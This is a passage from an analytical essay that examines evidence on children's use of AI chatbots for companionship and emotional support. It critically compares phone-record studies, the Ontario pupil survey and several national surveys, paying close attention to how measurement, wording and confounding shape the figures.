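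Some skills should be easier to rehearse than others. A child can draft an opening line or an apology in advance, and can even ask a chatbot to play an annoyed friend, which restores some of the missing friction. But she can't rehearse the fear of losing the friend, because she can always restart the chat. Rehearsal may therefore help more with starting a conversation than with staying in it when it goes wrong.

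Asking a chatbot for advice can also lead to having it write the messages. A high school friend of Nair's relied on an AI companion for heart-to-heart conversations with his girlfriend. Fortune reports that he later had the chatbot write the text message that ended their two-year relationship. A survey that measured only whether he had used the chatbot's help in real life would have counted him as a success.

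Another reply is that the social-skills argument applies only to children who have friends to practise with. A boy who eats lunch alone loses no practice by talking to a chatbot in the evening. Ha and colleagues accept that AI can offer information and guidance to teenagers who are disabled, LGBTQ or living in rural areas, or who have little access to counselling. Dr. Ice told the Child Mind Institute that a teenager can use a chatbot to explore an identity that might not feel safe to express at school. These children often have nobody else to ask, and a fair comparison should take that into account.

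A chatbot may sometimes help a child stand up to another person. In ParentMap, a therapist describes a teenage patient whose boyfriend was controlling and jealous, and threatened suicide if she talked of leaving him. Her parents and therapist couldn't get her to leave, and the girl said her secret AI companion finally made the difference. The therapist still worries that such companions will teach children to expect friends and partners to always give way. As with Madelyn, a single case can show that this happens but not how often, and the girl may already have been close to leaving.

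The hopeful and worried accounts both assume that what children learn with chatbots carries over to people. If a shy child can rehearse an apology with a chatbot and then use it on the playground, she may also come to expect instant agreement from other children. There is no obvious reason to expect only the good lessons to transfer. If nothing transfers, rehearsal doesn't help and unrealistic expectations do no harm, and the main remaining worry is that children miss out on practice with people.

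### Which steps have evidence behind them

The best-supported part of the argument is that friends are valuable. In a 2020 study of more than 1,000 teenagers, described by its author in Scientific American, those who had been bullied said that staying close to a friend helped far more than any other strategy. Losing a friend is therefore a serious matter, but the study doesn't test whether quarrels and snubs teach children to keep friends, and the case for friction depends on that. Some children may learn more from watching a patient older sister than from a year of falling out with people.

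There is also good evidence that chatbots are agreeable. It is less certain that agreeable company leads children to see less of other people. Fang and colleagues (2025) had people talk to ChatGPT about personal or impersonal topics. Loneliness fell at first, but the heaviest users became lonelier and socialised less, according to FAU Lab Schools' *High School Students & AI Companion Use*. This pattern would be expected if chatbot use displaced time with other people. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so those already withdrawing from others may have used it most.

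Researchers at Drexel University (2026) found that some teenagers worried their attachments to companion chatbots were becoming unhealthy and affecting their lives offline. Their worry deserves some weight because they can notice when they skip a party or neglect a friend, though it is harder for them to know whether they would have gone to the party without the chatbot.

Supporters of the argument sometimes fill the gap in evidence with research on social media. After Babel, a newsletter on technology and childhood, cites a study of 1,643 adults in which people who used social media mainly to maintain relationships were lonelier the more time they spent on it. The newsletter takes this as a sign that a tool meant to keep people close had driven many of them apart. But lonely people might spend more time online trying to keep up with friends, so this study also leaves cause and effect unclear.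 The comparison with chatbots is imperfect too, because people on social media are interacting with other people.

The step in the argument with the least evidence is the claim that children who use chatbots for company become less socially skilled. To test it, researchers would need a measure of social skill that doesn't rely on the child's own opinion, such as classmates' ratings or trained observers' scores of a staged disagreement. In the review that Hopelab commissioned, the UNC team found that most research on adolescents and AI concerned education, while few studies covered mental health and even fewer covered companionship or social development. The whole circle is harder to test because researchers would need to measure chatbot use, time with peers and social skill in the same children several times.

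Ha is now leading a study that could supply part of this. ASU News reports that her team is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners and will follow them for 18 months, using data from their mobile devices. Because the partners are included, the researchers won't have to rely on one person's account of a relationship. But adolescents with romantic partners have already managed some of what, according to the argument, chatbot users will find hard, and many will be older than Madelyn.

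## What records from children's phones show

The argument that chatbots take time away from friends depends on how long children spend with them, and children's own estimates are unreliable. Two studies published in 2026 used records from children's devices instead. Maheux, the UNC psychologist, led both, working with UNC colleagues and employees of Aura, a Boston company that sells parents an app for monitoring their children's phones and tablets. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) measured how long children used AI apps. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, 2026) examined what they typed. Both draw on the same pool of Aura customers, so they are not independent of each other. Neither measured loneliness or any other distress.

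### How many children used AI apps

Aura offers an optional keyboard that replaces the device's own and records which app a child is typing in. For the first study, published in JAMA Network Open in February, the researchers added internet traffic data for ChatGPT, the only AI app they could reliably identify that way. The data run from September 2024 to the start of April 2025, excluding Thanksgiving week and the Christmas holidays, and cover 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 for an average of 141 days each.

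Parents agree in Aura's terms to let researchers use anonymised data, and a review board waived separate consent. Families therefore couldn't opt out of the study over its focus on AI, as they can with a school survey. But the children in the sample are probably supervised more closely than most, because their parents pay for monitoring software.

About a third of the children had used an AI app on their own device. The share rose steeply with age, and the figures for 10- to 14-year-olds match Maheux's pilot data. The table leaves out the 215 youngest children, only 12 of whom had used an AI app.

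| Age | Children | Used an AI app | Mean minutes a day among users | Median minutes a day among users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 522 | 9% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 10–12 | 2,366 | 20% | 2.50 | 0.14 |
| 13–14 | 2,139 | 42% | 2.45 | 0.17 |
| 15–17 | 1,246 | 50% | 2.33 | 0.28 |
| All, 4–17 | 6,488 | 32% | 2.37 | 0.18 |

Of the children who used AI, 79 percent used ChatGPT. In its February press release, Aura (2026) emphasised that 41 percent of the commonly used apps were marketed for companionship. That is 7 of 17 apps, and most of the seven had few users. Their user counts add up to 423, or 20 percent of the children who used AI, but the true share is lower if some children used more than one of these apps.

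### How a few heavy users change the average

The median user averaged 0.18 minutes of chatbot use a day, or about 11 seconds, meaning that half of users averaged less than this. Over 141 days, that adds up to about 25 minutes, which might be a few homework questions or one long evening.

Half the users averaged no more than 0.18 minutes a day, and another quarter averaged no more than 0.84. Even if every child in these two groups were at the top of their range, they would account for only 13 percent of the total time, so the heaviest quarter of users must account for at least 87 percent. One child averaged nearly three hours a day.

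An invented example shows why the mean is so far above the median. Suppose ten pupils use a chatbot for 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 40 minutes a day. The mean is 5 minutes and the median is 1.5, although nine of the ten pupils use it for 2 minutes or less. If the heaviest user stopped, the mean would fall from 5 minutes to 1, while the median would fall only from 1.5 to 1.

The same pupil can also create a correlation between use and loneliness. Suppose the three non-users score 4, 5 and 6 on the three-question loneliness scale, the two one-minute users score 4 and 6, and the four two-minute users score 4, 5, 5 and 6. The correlation among these nine is zero. Adding the tenth pupil raises it to 0.84 if she has the highest possible score, 9, or lowers it to −0.61 if she has the lowest, 3.

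No single child has that much influence in a sample of thousands, but a few dozen very heavy users could have a lot. Researchers can reduce their influence by ranking children from lightest to heaviest user instead of using minutes. In the example, ranking both use and loneliness cuts the correlation from 0.84 to 0.30.

Maheux and colleagues used rank-based tests for this reason, and the results sometimes differ from the pattern in the means. The 10- to 12-year-olds had the highest mean use of any age group, but in these tests older users generally ranked higher for time spent on AI. Mean use was higher at weekends (2.71 minutes against 2.23 on weekdays), but the tests showed more use on weekdays. Most children seem to have used AI a little more during the school week, while a few used it for hours at weekends.

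"Heavier use" can therefore mean very different amounts of use. Splitting these users at the median would put a child who averaged 12 seconds a day in the heavier half. Across all 6,488 children, the median would be zero, so any use would count as heavier than typical. If pupils in the UNC survey used AI similarly, many of its heavier users may barely use it.

According to the study's abstract, the heaviest users exceeded 40 minutes a day. That figure appears to be three standard deviations above the weekend mean, and the equivalent for all days is 34 minutes. Because it is a threshold, it doesn't show how many children passed it. Fewer than 144 of the 2,072 users, or 7 percent, could have averaged 34 minutes, because 144 users at that average would account for all the recorded time, leaving none for the other users.

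These figures are a problem for the simplest version of the displacement explanation, which depends on lost time alone. Most of the users lost very little time to AI apps. The apps took up 0.4 percent of all smartphone time, and the children spent 1.5 minutes on AI for every 100 minutes on social apps. Lost time could still matter for the heaviest users, and use has probably grown since April 2025. The records also can't rule out harms that take little time, such as learning to expect instant agreement.

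### What children typed

The second study, in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, covers 3,363 children who used at least one of 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. More than half were aged 11 to 14. Maheux's team grouped everything a child typed into one app on one day into a single record, which they call a user-app-day, and collected 42,355 of them. Use was again very uneven, with a median of four user-app-days per child and a maximum of 364.

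There was too much material to read by hand, so the researchers defined 11 themes, such as friend-like talk and role-play, and had an OpenAI language model label each app-day with every theme it contained. They compared its labels with the ones people had given to 360 records. The model scored 0.81 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. That score is good overall but less reassuring for rare themes. If 3 percent of those records involved emotional support, the check on that theme would rest on about 11 examples.

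The table shows the themes most closely related to companionship and the most common themes. The last column gives the average number of app-days with each theme among children who had at least one.

| Theme | Children with at least one such app-day | Share of all app-days | Average such app-days per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool | 83% | 62% | 9.4 |
| Friend-like talk | 25% | 6% | 3.1 |
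| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 12% | 3% | 3.1 |
| Practising for real conversations | 15% | 3% | 2.4 |
| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% | 7.1 |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% | 11.8 |
| Violence, including in role-play | 21% | 15% | 9.2 |

A quarter of the children talked to a chatbot as a friend at least once, but those who did averaged only about three such app-days in nine months. One friendly question, such as asking the chatbot how its day was going, could be enough to count. Regular conversations like Madelyn's would normally produce many more app-days, so friendships like hers seem to have been rare in this group, although the records may have gaps.

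Role-play was less common than friend-like talk, but the children who did it returned to it more often. Maheux suggests that some may cope with distress through role-play instead of asking for help. If so, the figures for friend-like talk and emotional support don't capture all of children's use of AI for company. Children typed more words on app-days that involved emotional support than on those when they used AI as a tool, and they typed the most when the conversation involved violence.

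The study clearly supports the idea that children use general-purpose chatbots as companions. More than 450 children used ChatGPT as a friend, over half of the 852 who had friend-like conversations with any app. More than 250 used ChatGPT for support with feelings such as sadness or anxiety. A parent who blocked only companion apps would miss most of this use.

Children under 12 used AI as a tool on about half of app-days, compared with 80 percent at ages 16 and 17, and role-play and violence were more common among the younger children. But percentages of app-days give heavy users more weight. The 209 eleven-year-olds had 2,401 app-days in total, so a single child with 364 would account for 15 percent of them.

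### Aura's part in the research

Estimates of how often children use AI for companionship depend heavily on the definition. In December 2025, Aura (2025) announced that children use AI for companionship "42% of the time", citing over 3,000 children and 42,000 days of activity. These appear to be the same records as in the July study, where friend-like talk made up 6 percent of app-days and support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness made up 3 percent. Adding all role-play and support for anger brings the total to 43 percent, though this counts app-days with several themes more than once. Aura may have used a similarly broad definition, which would count all role-play, including a pretend sword fight, as companionship.

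In its release on the July study, Aura (2026) wrongly says that 62 percent of children use AI as a tool. The correct figure is 83 percent, and 62 percent is the share of app-days.

Aura employs five of the February study's eight authors and six of the July study's nine, and some of them hold shares or share options in the company. Aura employees also did the statistical analysis for both studies. Maheux, Telzer and their UNC colleague Kaitlyn Burnell declare support from the Winston Family Foundation, which funds UNC's Winston Center. Telzer has served as an expert witness in lawsuits over social media, and Burnell has been paid to consult on such cases.

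Aura gains when parents worry about what their children do online, though this interest doesn't make the findings wrong. In the July release, its scientific adviser Scott Kollins says it is critical for parents to have "tools like Aura". The finding that most children barely use AI apps is easier to believe because it does little to help sell monitoring software. The figures on violence and sexual role-play warrant an independent check, which will be difficult because the raw data are not public.

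### What phone records miss

Aura's keyboard can't capture what a child says aloud to a chatbot, and the studies leave out chatbots that children open in a web browser. The July study also excludes chatbots inside other apps, such as Snapchat's, so it would miss a boy who does his homework with ChatGPT on a school laptop and talks to Snapchat's chatbot on the bus. These gaps could distort the mix of uses as well as total chatbot use, since Maheux and colleagues think that children may do more homework in browsers and seek more companionship in phone apps.

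Shared devices cause the opposite problem by adding other people's conversations to a child's records. The July study includes eight users recorded as one-year-olds, so either their parents entered the wrong birth year or someone else was using the device. Some older children's records probably include a sibling's conversations too.

Children can also switch the keyboard off, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so. Research with a different monitoring app suggests that a lot of data could go missing even if they leave it on. *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens with rates of use by sex* (Alexander, Linkersdörfer and colleagues, 2024) tracked more than 1,400 Americans aged about 14 for three weeks. iPhone users had no keyboard data on 49 percent of days, compared with 13 percent for Android users, partly because iPhones sometimes switched back to Apple's own keyboard.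 Nearly 99 percent of the children in Aura's July study used Apple devices.

If Aura's keyboard missed half of all use, the true median in the February study would still be only about 22 seconds a day. Missing data would matter more if heavy users had more of it. Alexander and colleagues found a slight sign of this, as iPhone users with more missing days reported somewhat more screen time.

The July study shows what a child typed, but not what the chatbot replied or why the child was using it. A girl who asks a chatbot how to make up with a friend may want advice or company for the evening. She could type the same words in either case, so researchers would have to ask her why.

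### What children misremember

Children also misjudge their own phone use. In research by Alexander and colleagues, Android users reported only three hours of use a day, but their phones recorded about five. The correlation between recorded and reported time was 0.35, so many of the teenagers who reported the most use did not have the most recorded use. Typing is also an imperfect measure. The correlation between the number of keystrokes and the time apps were open was only 0.33, because people can use a phone for hours without typing much.

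Recall seems to be better for recent and specific activities. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, studied 495 of the Android users in the same research programme. For social media, the correlation between recorded and reported time was 0.64 when teenagers described the three weeks of tracking and 0.50 when they described the past year. More than half were still off by at least half an hour a day when describing the past year. The phone records were much less complete for games, showing about half an hour a day when the teenagers reported two and a half hours, largely because most gaming took place on other devices. Phone records could also miss chatbot use on laptops.

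These errors can affect the measured link between phone use and distress. Zhao and colleagues found that teenagers who reported more social media use had slightly more parent-rated symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, but found no such association with recorded use. An unhappy teenager may remember an evening on the phone as longer than it was, or feel worse about it and so report more. The self-reports may also have captured something real that the phone records missed, and the links were weak (standardised coefficients of 0.05 and 0.06, on a scale similar to a correlation). Unhappy children could also overreport their chatbot use, and a survey that relies on their own estimates couldn't detect this.

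Maheux told Contemporary Pediatrics that future studies should combine behavioural data with children's own accounts. Aura is already collecting both from more than 500 participants in the TECHWISE study. If the questionnaires cover loneliness and the records cover chatbots, researchers could test whether distress is linked to the AI use devices record or only to the use children report.

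## The Ontario study of nearly 40,000 pupils

Maheux's phone records show what children typed to chatbots, but not how those children were feeling. Pupils in a Canadian study answered questions about both. Kamilla Bonnesen and Tracy Vaillancourt of the University of Ottawa, with colleagues there and in Toronto, analysed anonymous questionnaires from 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12. The pupils filled them in at school between May 2025 and March 2026 as part of a wider project, the Ontario Health and Peer Relations Study. Their average age was about 13, and they came from four school boards, the local authorities that run schools in the province. JAMA Pediatrics published the results online on 31 August 2026.

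The researchers asked separately about schoolwork and emotional use. For emotional use, they asked whether pupils had gone to a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about friends, parents or other people, according to El Litoral's *Chatbots y salud mental* (2026). Of all the pupils, 8,408 (21.1 percent) had done so.

The researchers measured emotional problems with seven questions about symptoms of anxiety and depression from the Ontario Child Health Study Emotional Behavioural Scales. Scores run from 0 to 14, and 7 or more counts as a clinical level of problems, as B.T.'s *Hver femte unge bruger AI til at håndtere følelsesmæssige problemer* (2026) explains. Each question is worth up to two points, so a pupil who gives the middle answer to all seven reaches the cut-off. Researchers had checked the cut-off against structured diagnostic interviews, but reaching it is not a diagnosis,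 as Horváth (2026) notes in *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben*. About 35 percent of the Ontario pupils reached it, which suggests that this group includes many children with fairly mild problems.

### Who turned to a chatbot

Medimap's *One in Five Students Is Asking a Chatbot for Emotional Advice* reports that 34.2 percent of gender-diverse pupils had used a chatbot for emotional help, compared with 27.2 percent of girls and 14.2 percent of boys. Use for emotional help also rose with age. Medical Dialogues reports that Black and Indigenous pupils and those from other racial and ethnic minorities were more likely than white pupils to use AI this way.

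These differences complicate any comparison of chatbot users with other pupils. Girls generally report more anxiety and low mood than boys, so a group with more girls will tend to report more emotional problems even if chatbots have no effect.

### Twice the rate of emotional problems

Among pupils who had used a chatbot for emotional help, 57.7 percent reached the clinical cut-off, compared with 29.2 percent of those who had not. Bonnesen and colleagues reported a prevalence ratio (the first percentage divided by the second) of 1.98, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.91 to 2.04, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

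The same percentages give an odds ratio of (57.7 ÷ 42.3) ÷ (29.2 ÷ 70.8), or about 3.3, which looks much larger because emotional problems were so common in these schools.

Given the question, the users were almost certain to be more distressed than other pupils, because a child who isn't troubled has little reason to ask anyone for help with her feelings. The White Hatter's *When Kids Turn to AI for Emotional Support* compares this to a hospital waiting room, where people are sicker than in a coffee shop although the room didn't make them ill.

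B.T. reports that 43.2 percent of pupils had used a chatbot for school tasks. By comparison, heavier use for schoolwork was only modestly linked to emotional problems. This makes it more likely that the UNC survey's link between distress and AI use in general reflects a stronger link with emotional use, weakened by including other uses.

The difference between the two uses also suggests that displacement through lost time is not the whole explanation. The modest link with schoolwork may partly reflect displacement, but it may also arise because unhappy pupils fall behind and need more help.

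### Adjusting for loneliness and mattering

The emotional users were lonelier than other pupils and had a weaker sense of mattering, which means feeling important to other people and valued by them. A weak sense of mattering overlaps with loneliness but isn't the same, since a boy who has company every lunchtime can still believe that nobody would notice if he changed schools.

Adjusting for loneliness means comparing pupils who are about equally lonely. A hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, 200 of whom use a chatbot for emotional help, shows how this can change the result.

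| Pupils in the invented school | Emotional users with emotional problems | Other pupils with emotional problems | Prevalence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 90 of 120 (75%) | 96 of 160 (60%) | 1.25 |
| Not lonely | 20 of 80 (25%) | 128 of 640 (20%) | 1.25 |
| All | 110 of 200 (55%) | 224 of 800 (28%) | 1.96 |

Across the whole school, users have emotional problems at almost twice the rate of other pupils, but among equally lonely pupils the rate is only 1.25 times as high. Most of the overall difference is because 60 percent of users are lonely, compared with 20 percent of other pupils.

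Bonnesen and colleagues used statistical models to adjust for demographic differences, loneliness, mattering and the use of AI for schoolwork. Emotional users still had a 26 percent higher prevalence of clinical-level problems, uOttawa reports. The link was much stronger before adjustment, when the excess was 98 percent. If 30 percent of otherwise similar pupils had emotional problems, a 26 percent excess would mean a rate of about 38 percent among emotional users.

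So the factors in the model don't fully explain the link, provided the researchers measured them well, which is hard to do. Suppose the invented school has the same numbers of lonely pupils as before, but emotional problems affect 70 percent of lonely pupils and 15 percent of the rest, whether or not they use a chatbot. Adjusting perfectly for loneliness would then remove the link. But if the questionnaire puts one pupil in ten in the wrong loneliness group, chatbot users will still have 1.25 times the other pupils' rate of problems among those scored as lonely, and 1.39 times among those scored as not lonely. This is because 14 percent of the users scored as not lonely are in fact lonely, compared with 3 percent of the other pupils with that score. The Ontario researchers' measures may have been better, but ordinary questionnaire errors could produce much of a 26 percent excess.

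Adjustment can also remove too much. If a girl's conversations with a chatbot make her lonelier, and the loneliness makes her depressed, comparing her only with equally lonely girls hides that harm. If she was lonely first and went to the chatbot because of it, adjusting for loneliness is correct. The calculation is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The fall from 98 to 26 percent therefore doesn't show that chatbots can explain at most a quarter of the original excess.

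Other common causes remain possible because bullying and family trouble are not among the factors that uOttawa lists. If 40 percent of emotional users were bullied, compared with 20 percent of other pupils who were just as lonely and felt they mattered just as much, bullying would have to make emotional problems about 2.8 times as common to produce the whole 26 percent excess. So large an effect seems unlikely from bullying alone, especially as adjusting for loneliness should already have removed some of its influence. But bullying, quarrelling parents and a recent break-up could together produce the whole excess.

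Even if researchers adjusted for every other relevant factor, they could not tell whether anxiety or chatbot use came first. Among equally lonely pupils, the more anxious ones may turn to chatbots, or chatbots may make some of them more anxious. In either case, chatbot users would still be more anxious on average after adjustment. Studies that measure the same people repeatedly are designed to establish the order.

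### Emotional use as a warning sign

Bonnesen told uOttawa that the results don't mean AI is causing the pupils' struggles, and that using it this way may be a sign that a young person needs more human support. According to Horváth, the researchers suspect that children who are already struggling turn to chatbots, though they accept that their study can't prove it.

The size of the difference supports them. If emotional chatbot use had caused all of the raw difference, it would have doubled users' chance of reaching the cut-off, and about half of the users with emotional problems would not have had them otherwise. That seems too large an effect for what is probably fairly light use. In Maheux's phone records, children who sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness did so on an average of about three app-days in nine months, though the records missed some use and the Ontario pupils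 may use chatbots more.

Horváth reports that McBain, a senior analyst at the research institute RAND, told JAMA about an American survey in which young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice were more likely to have talked to a doctor about their mental health. This gives some indirect support to the idea that their troubles began before they used a chatbot, although some may have seen the doctor afterwards.

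Chatbots may still harm children who are already distressed. Nagata and colleagues suggest that distress can lead adolescents to chatbots and that problematic use can then worsen their existing vulnerabilities. Bonnesen is also worried, and told B.T. that chatbots are very good at imitating empathy and telling users what they want to hear, and that young people have already been harmed.

The unadjusted figures are the right ones for judging whether emotional use is a good warning sign, because a teacher who learns that a pupil confides in a chatbot doesn't usually have the pupil's loneliness score. In a school of 1,000 pupils with the Ontario rates, 211 would be emotional users, and about 122 of them would reach the cut-off. About 230 of the other 789 pupils would also reach it. More than half of the emotional users would be struggling, so it is reasonable for a teacher to talk to a pupil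 who uses a chatbot this way. But emotional use would be a poor screening test, because a school that checked only on emotional users would miss about two-thirds of the pupils with emotional problems.

If the school counsellor already knows how lonely the pupil is and whether she feels she matters, the adjusted figure is more relevant. Chatbot use then adds some information, but much less than it would otherwise.

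The sign also seems to be less informative for some pupils. The link with emotional problems was weaker among gender-diverse pupils than among boys, according to Medical Dialogues. One possible reason is that emotional problems are more common among gender-diverse pupils overall. If, for example, 60 percent of those who didn't use chatbots this way reached the cut-off, the prevalence ratio for users could not exceed 1.67, even if all of them reached it. The researchers found that the link did not differ significantly between school levels, so there is no clear reason to treat this use of chatbots as a sign only in older teenagers.

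Adults may seldom see this sign unless they ask. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports on an American survey of people aged 12 to 21. According to Horváth, 63.3 percent of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it.

These children may still get other help. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school pupils in England. Nearly all of those who used chatbots for mental health support also had help from friends, family or professional services, yet about two-thirds still wanted more. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* that use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. For many of these pupils, emotional chatbot use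 may be a sign that the help they have isn't enough, rather than that nobody has noticed them.

Vaillancourt recommends that adults respond with an open, nonjudgmental conversation. This advice is sensible whether chatbot use causes distress or results from it, because a distressed child needs attention. The case for taking the chatbot away depends much more on whether it is causing harm. If it isn't, the child may simply lose a source of comfort.

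### Comparing the Ontario and UNC figures

The Ontario study covered a much wider age range than UNC's survey of middle schoolers, but its overall figure of 21 percent for emotional use may still be roughly right for that group. If emotional use rose with age in a roughly straight line, the share among pupils of the average age, about 13, would be close to 21 percent. That age is towards the upper end of middle school, so the share in grades 6 to 8 would probably be slightly lower.

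The difference between the questions is more serious, because pupils can ask a chatbot for advice without wanting its company, or the reverse. If a survey asked the same pupils both questions and got 20 percent each time, the two groups could overlap completely or not at all. In Maheux's phone records, children who had talked to a chatbot as a friend outnumbered those who had sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness by about two to one.

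The Ottawa team also built on a Danish study in which 14.6 percent of participants reported having "friend-like" conversations with chatbots. Bonnesen told B.T. that the Danish and Canadian findings were strikingly similar. However, the Danish percentage is about a third lower than the Ontario one, and the Danish study's wording is closer to companionship.

The size of the Ontario sample also does not establish how common emotional use is elsewhere. A random sample of 39,761 pupils would have a margin of error of only 0.4 percentage points, but these pupils all came from four school boards in one Canadian province. The percentage could also have been noticeably different if the survey had been taken a few months earlier or later. Horváth reports that in RAND's American surveys, the share of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from 13.1 percent in February 2025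 to 19.2 percent that November. The Ontario figure combines answers from a ten-month period that included much of that rise.

The UNC and Ontario figures measure different, probably overlapping, kinds of use, so their closeness may be a coincidence. UNC treated loneliness as one of the outcomes linked to AI use, while the Ottawa team adjusted for it. The 26 percent excess the team found therefore applies to anxiety and depression among pupils who are about equally lonely, and can't show whether chatbots make children lonelier.

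## How many young people turn to chatbots for comfort

In surveys published in 2026, the share of young people who turn to chatbots for comfort ranged from 12 percent to about two-thirds. Most of the spread is probably because the researchers asked different questions of different age groups. UNC's figure of one in five can look high or low, depending on the survey it is compared with.

The lowest figure comes from *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), in which McClain, Anderson and colleagues at Pew Research Center found that 12 percent of American teenagers had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. A few weeks later, McBain and colleagues at RAND found that 19.2 percent of 12- to 21-year-olds had gone to one for mental health advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a sample survey despite being called a census, found that 37 percent of children who use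 AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

Two surveys in schools produced higher rates. One is reported in a preprint by Myers, Kouros and colleagues (2026), *Adolescents' Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support*. The other is by The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, which describes its sample in *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Chatterjee reported the results for NPR in October.

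In November, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of young people in 16 countries. Gault puts the sample at more than 16,000, but Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the exact number as 15,925.

In the table, a dash marks a detail that the abstract or news report leaves out.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the survey asked about | Period | Rate |
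|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, Pew | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Using chatbots "to get emotional support or advice" | Ever | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, RAND | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | Asking a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media, AI census | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17, March 2026 | How often they use AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems" | Ever, on a scale from daily to never | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all |
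| Common Sense Media, in Chatterjee | Tweens and teens, reported October 2026 | Any use of a chatbot or companion | Ever | Nearly half at 9–12, nearly three-quarters by 13 |
| The Jed Foundation | Over 5,500 US pupils aged 9–17, October 2025–April 2026 | Schoolwork, and also company or help when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | – | Nearly two-thirds |
| Myers and colleagues | 2,458 pupils aged 11–18, late 2025 | Social and emotional support | – | 49.5% |
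| Gallup, in Gault | 15,925 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries, published November 2026 | Using AI as a companion | – | 33% |
| UNC | Over 2,300 middle schoolers, reported September 2026 | Emotional companionship | – | One in five |

The two Common Sense Media surveys appear to be separate, because 58 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds in the AI census had used a chatbot, compared with nearly half in the survey Chatterjee reported. Chatterjee's article gives no companionship rate from that survey.

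### How the question changes the answer

Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" He would count as a user in RAND's survey, which asked about feeling nervous or stressed. He might well have answered no to Pew's question about emotional support, because worrying aloud about a grade may not feel like getting it. A strict question about companionship should exclude him, since he was looking for reassurance about a test rather than for a friend.

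Age also explains part of the gap between Pew's and RAND's rates. People aged 18 to 21 made up 40 percent of RAND's weighted sample, and 24.1 percent of them had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Without them, RAND's rate falls to about 16 percent, four points above Pew's, and chance could explain most of that difference.

Wording is also a problem for RAND's reported growth, from 13.1 to 19.2 percent. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reports the earlier survey, which asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous. The later survey added "stressed", which is probably the most common of these feelings during a school year. If three in every 100 respondents had asked a chatbot for help only when stressed, the added word would account for about half of the six-point rise. The earlier survey also drew on two panels, while the later one used only RAND's.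 RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) presents the change as growth of more than 40 percent in a year, although the surveys were only about nine months apart. Use has probably grown, but these two figures don't show how fast.

Common Sense Media's 37 percent is a share of AI users, who made up 86 percent of the children surveyed, so the share of all children is about 32 percent. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, the share is roughly 38 percent, three times Pew's figure for the same ages. The surveys were only about six months apart, so growth is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

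In the census, 14 of the 37 percentage points come from children who discuss their feelings with AI less than once a month, but the gap with RAND remains when only regular users are counted. About 20 percent of all the children in the census discussed feelings or problems with AI at least monthly, whereas 8 percent of RAND's respondents asked for mental health advice that often. The difference in wording probably matters more than the inclusion of occasional users, because "personal problems" could include a quarrel over a borrowed jacket, which few children would consider a mental health matter.

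The headline figure still depends on the frequency chosen, and could be about a third of children or about a ninth. Only 13 percent of AI users in the census, or about 11 percent of all the children, discussed their feelings with AI at least weekly.

The rate also depends on how researchers define a mental health conversation, even when they analyze chatbot conversations instead of surveying people. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. The strict definition required a real person seeking help with a psychological problem, and 0.21 percent of conversations met it. The loose definition included any conversation that touched on mental health, and 4.90 percent met it, 23 times as many.

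The loose figure is less reliable, though. A language model sorted the conversations, and in a check against human readers it wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the unrelated ones. At that rate, false flags alone could produce as many conversations as the loose definition found. The conversations also came from a public collection, not a sample of teenagers, so neither percentage is an estimate for young people.

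### Companions, friends and romances

The word "companion" is especially open to interpretation. Education Week suggested that confusion over the term may have slightly inflated the rate in Common Sense Media's 2025 companion survey. Gallup's 33 percent could have a similar problem, since respondents in 16 countries may have had different things in mind. Among people with AI friends, almost half of Australians rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent of Poles. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common.

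The pooled Gallup figure may also be too high for the United States. Young people there, in Canada and in Britain were the least interested in AI overall, and nearly half of them had used it no more than a few times in the past month. The respondents were older than middle schoolers, so the survey is a limited guide to American children of that age.

Asking about friends can inflate a rate much further. Landymore, in *An Astonishing Proportion of High Schoolers Have Had a “Romantic Relationship”*, reports that 19 percent of American high schoolers said they or a friend had used AI for a romantic relationship, but the headline leaves out the friends. If a random 2 percent of pupils had done this, and each pupil knew whether each of ten friends had, about 20 percent (1 − 0.98¹¹) could truthfully answer yes.

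### Whether younger pupils use chatbots more

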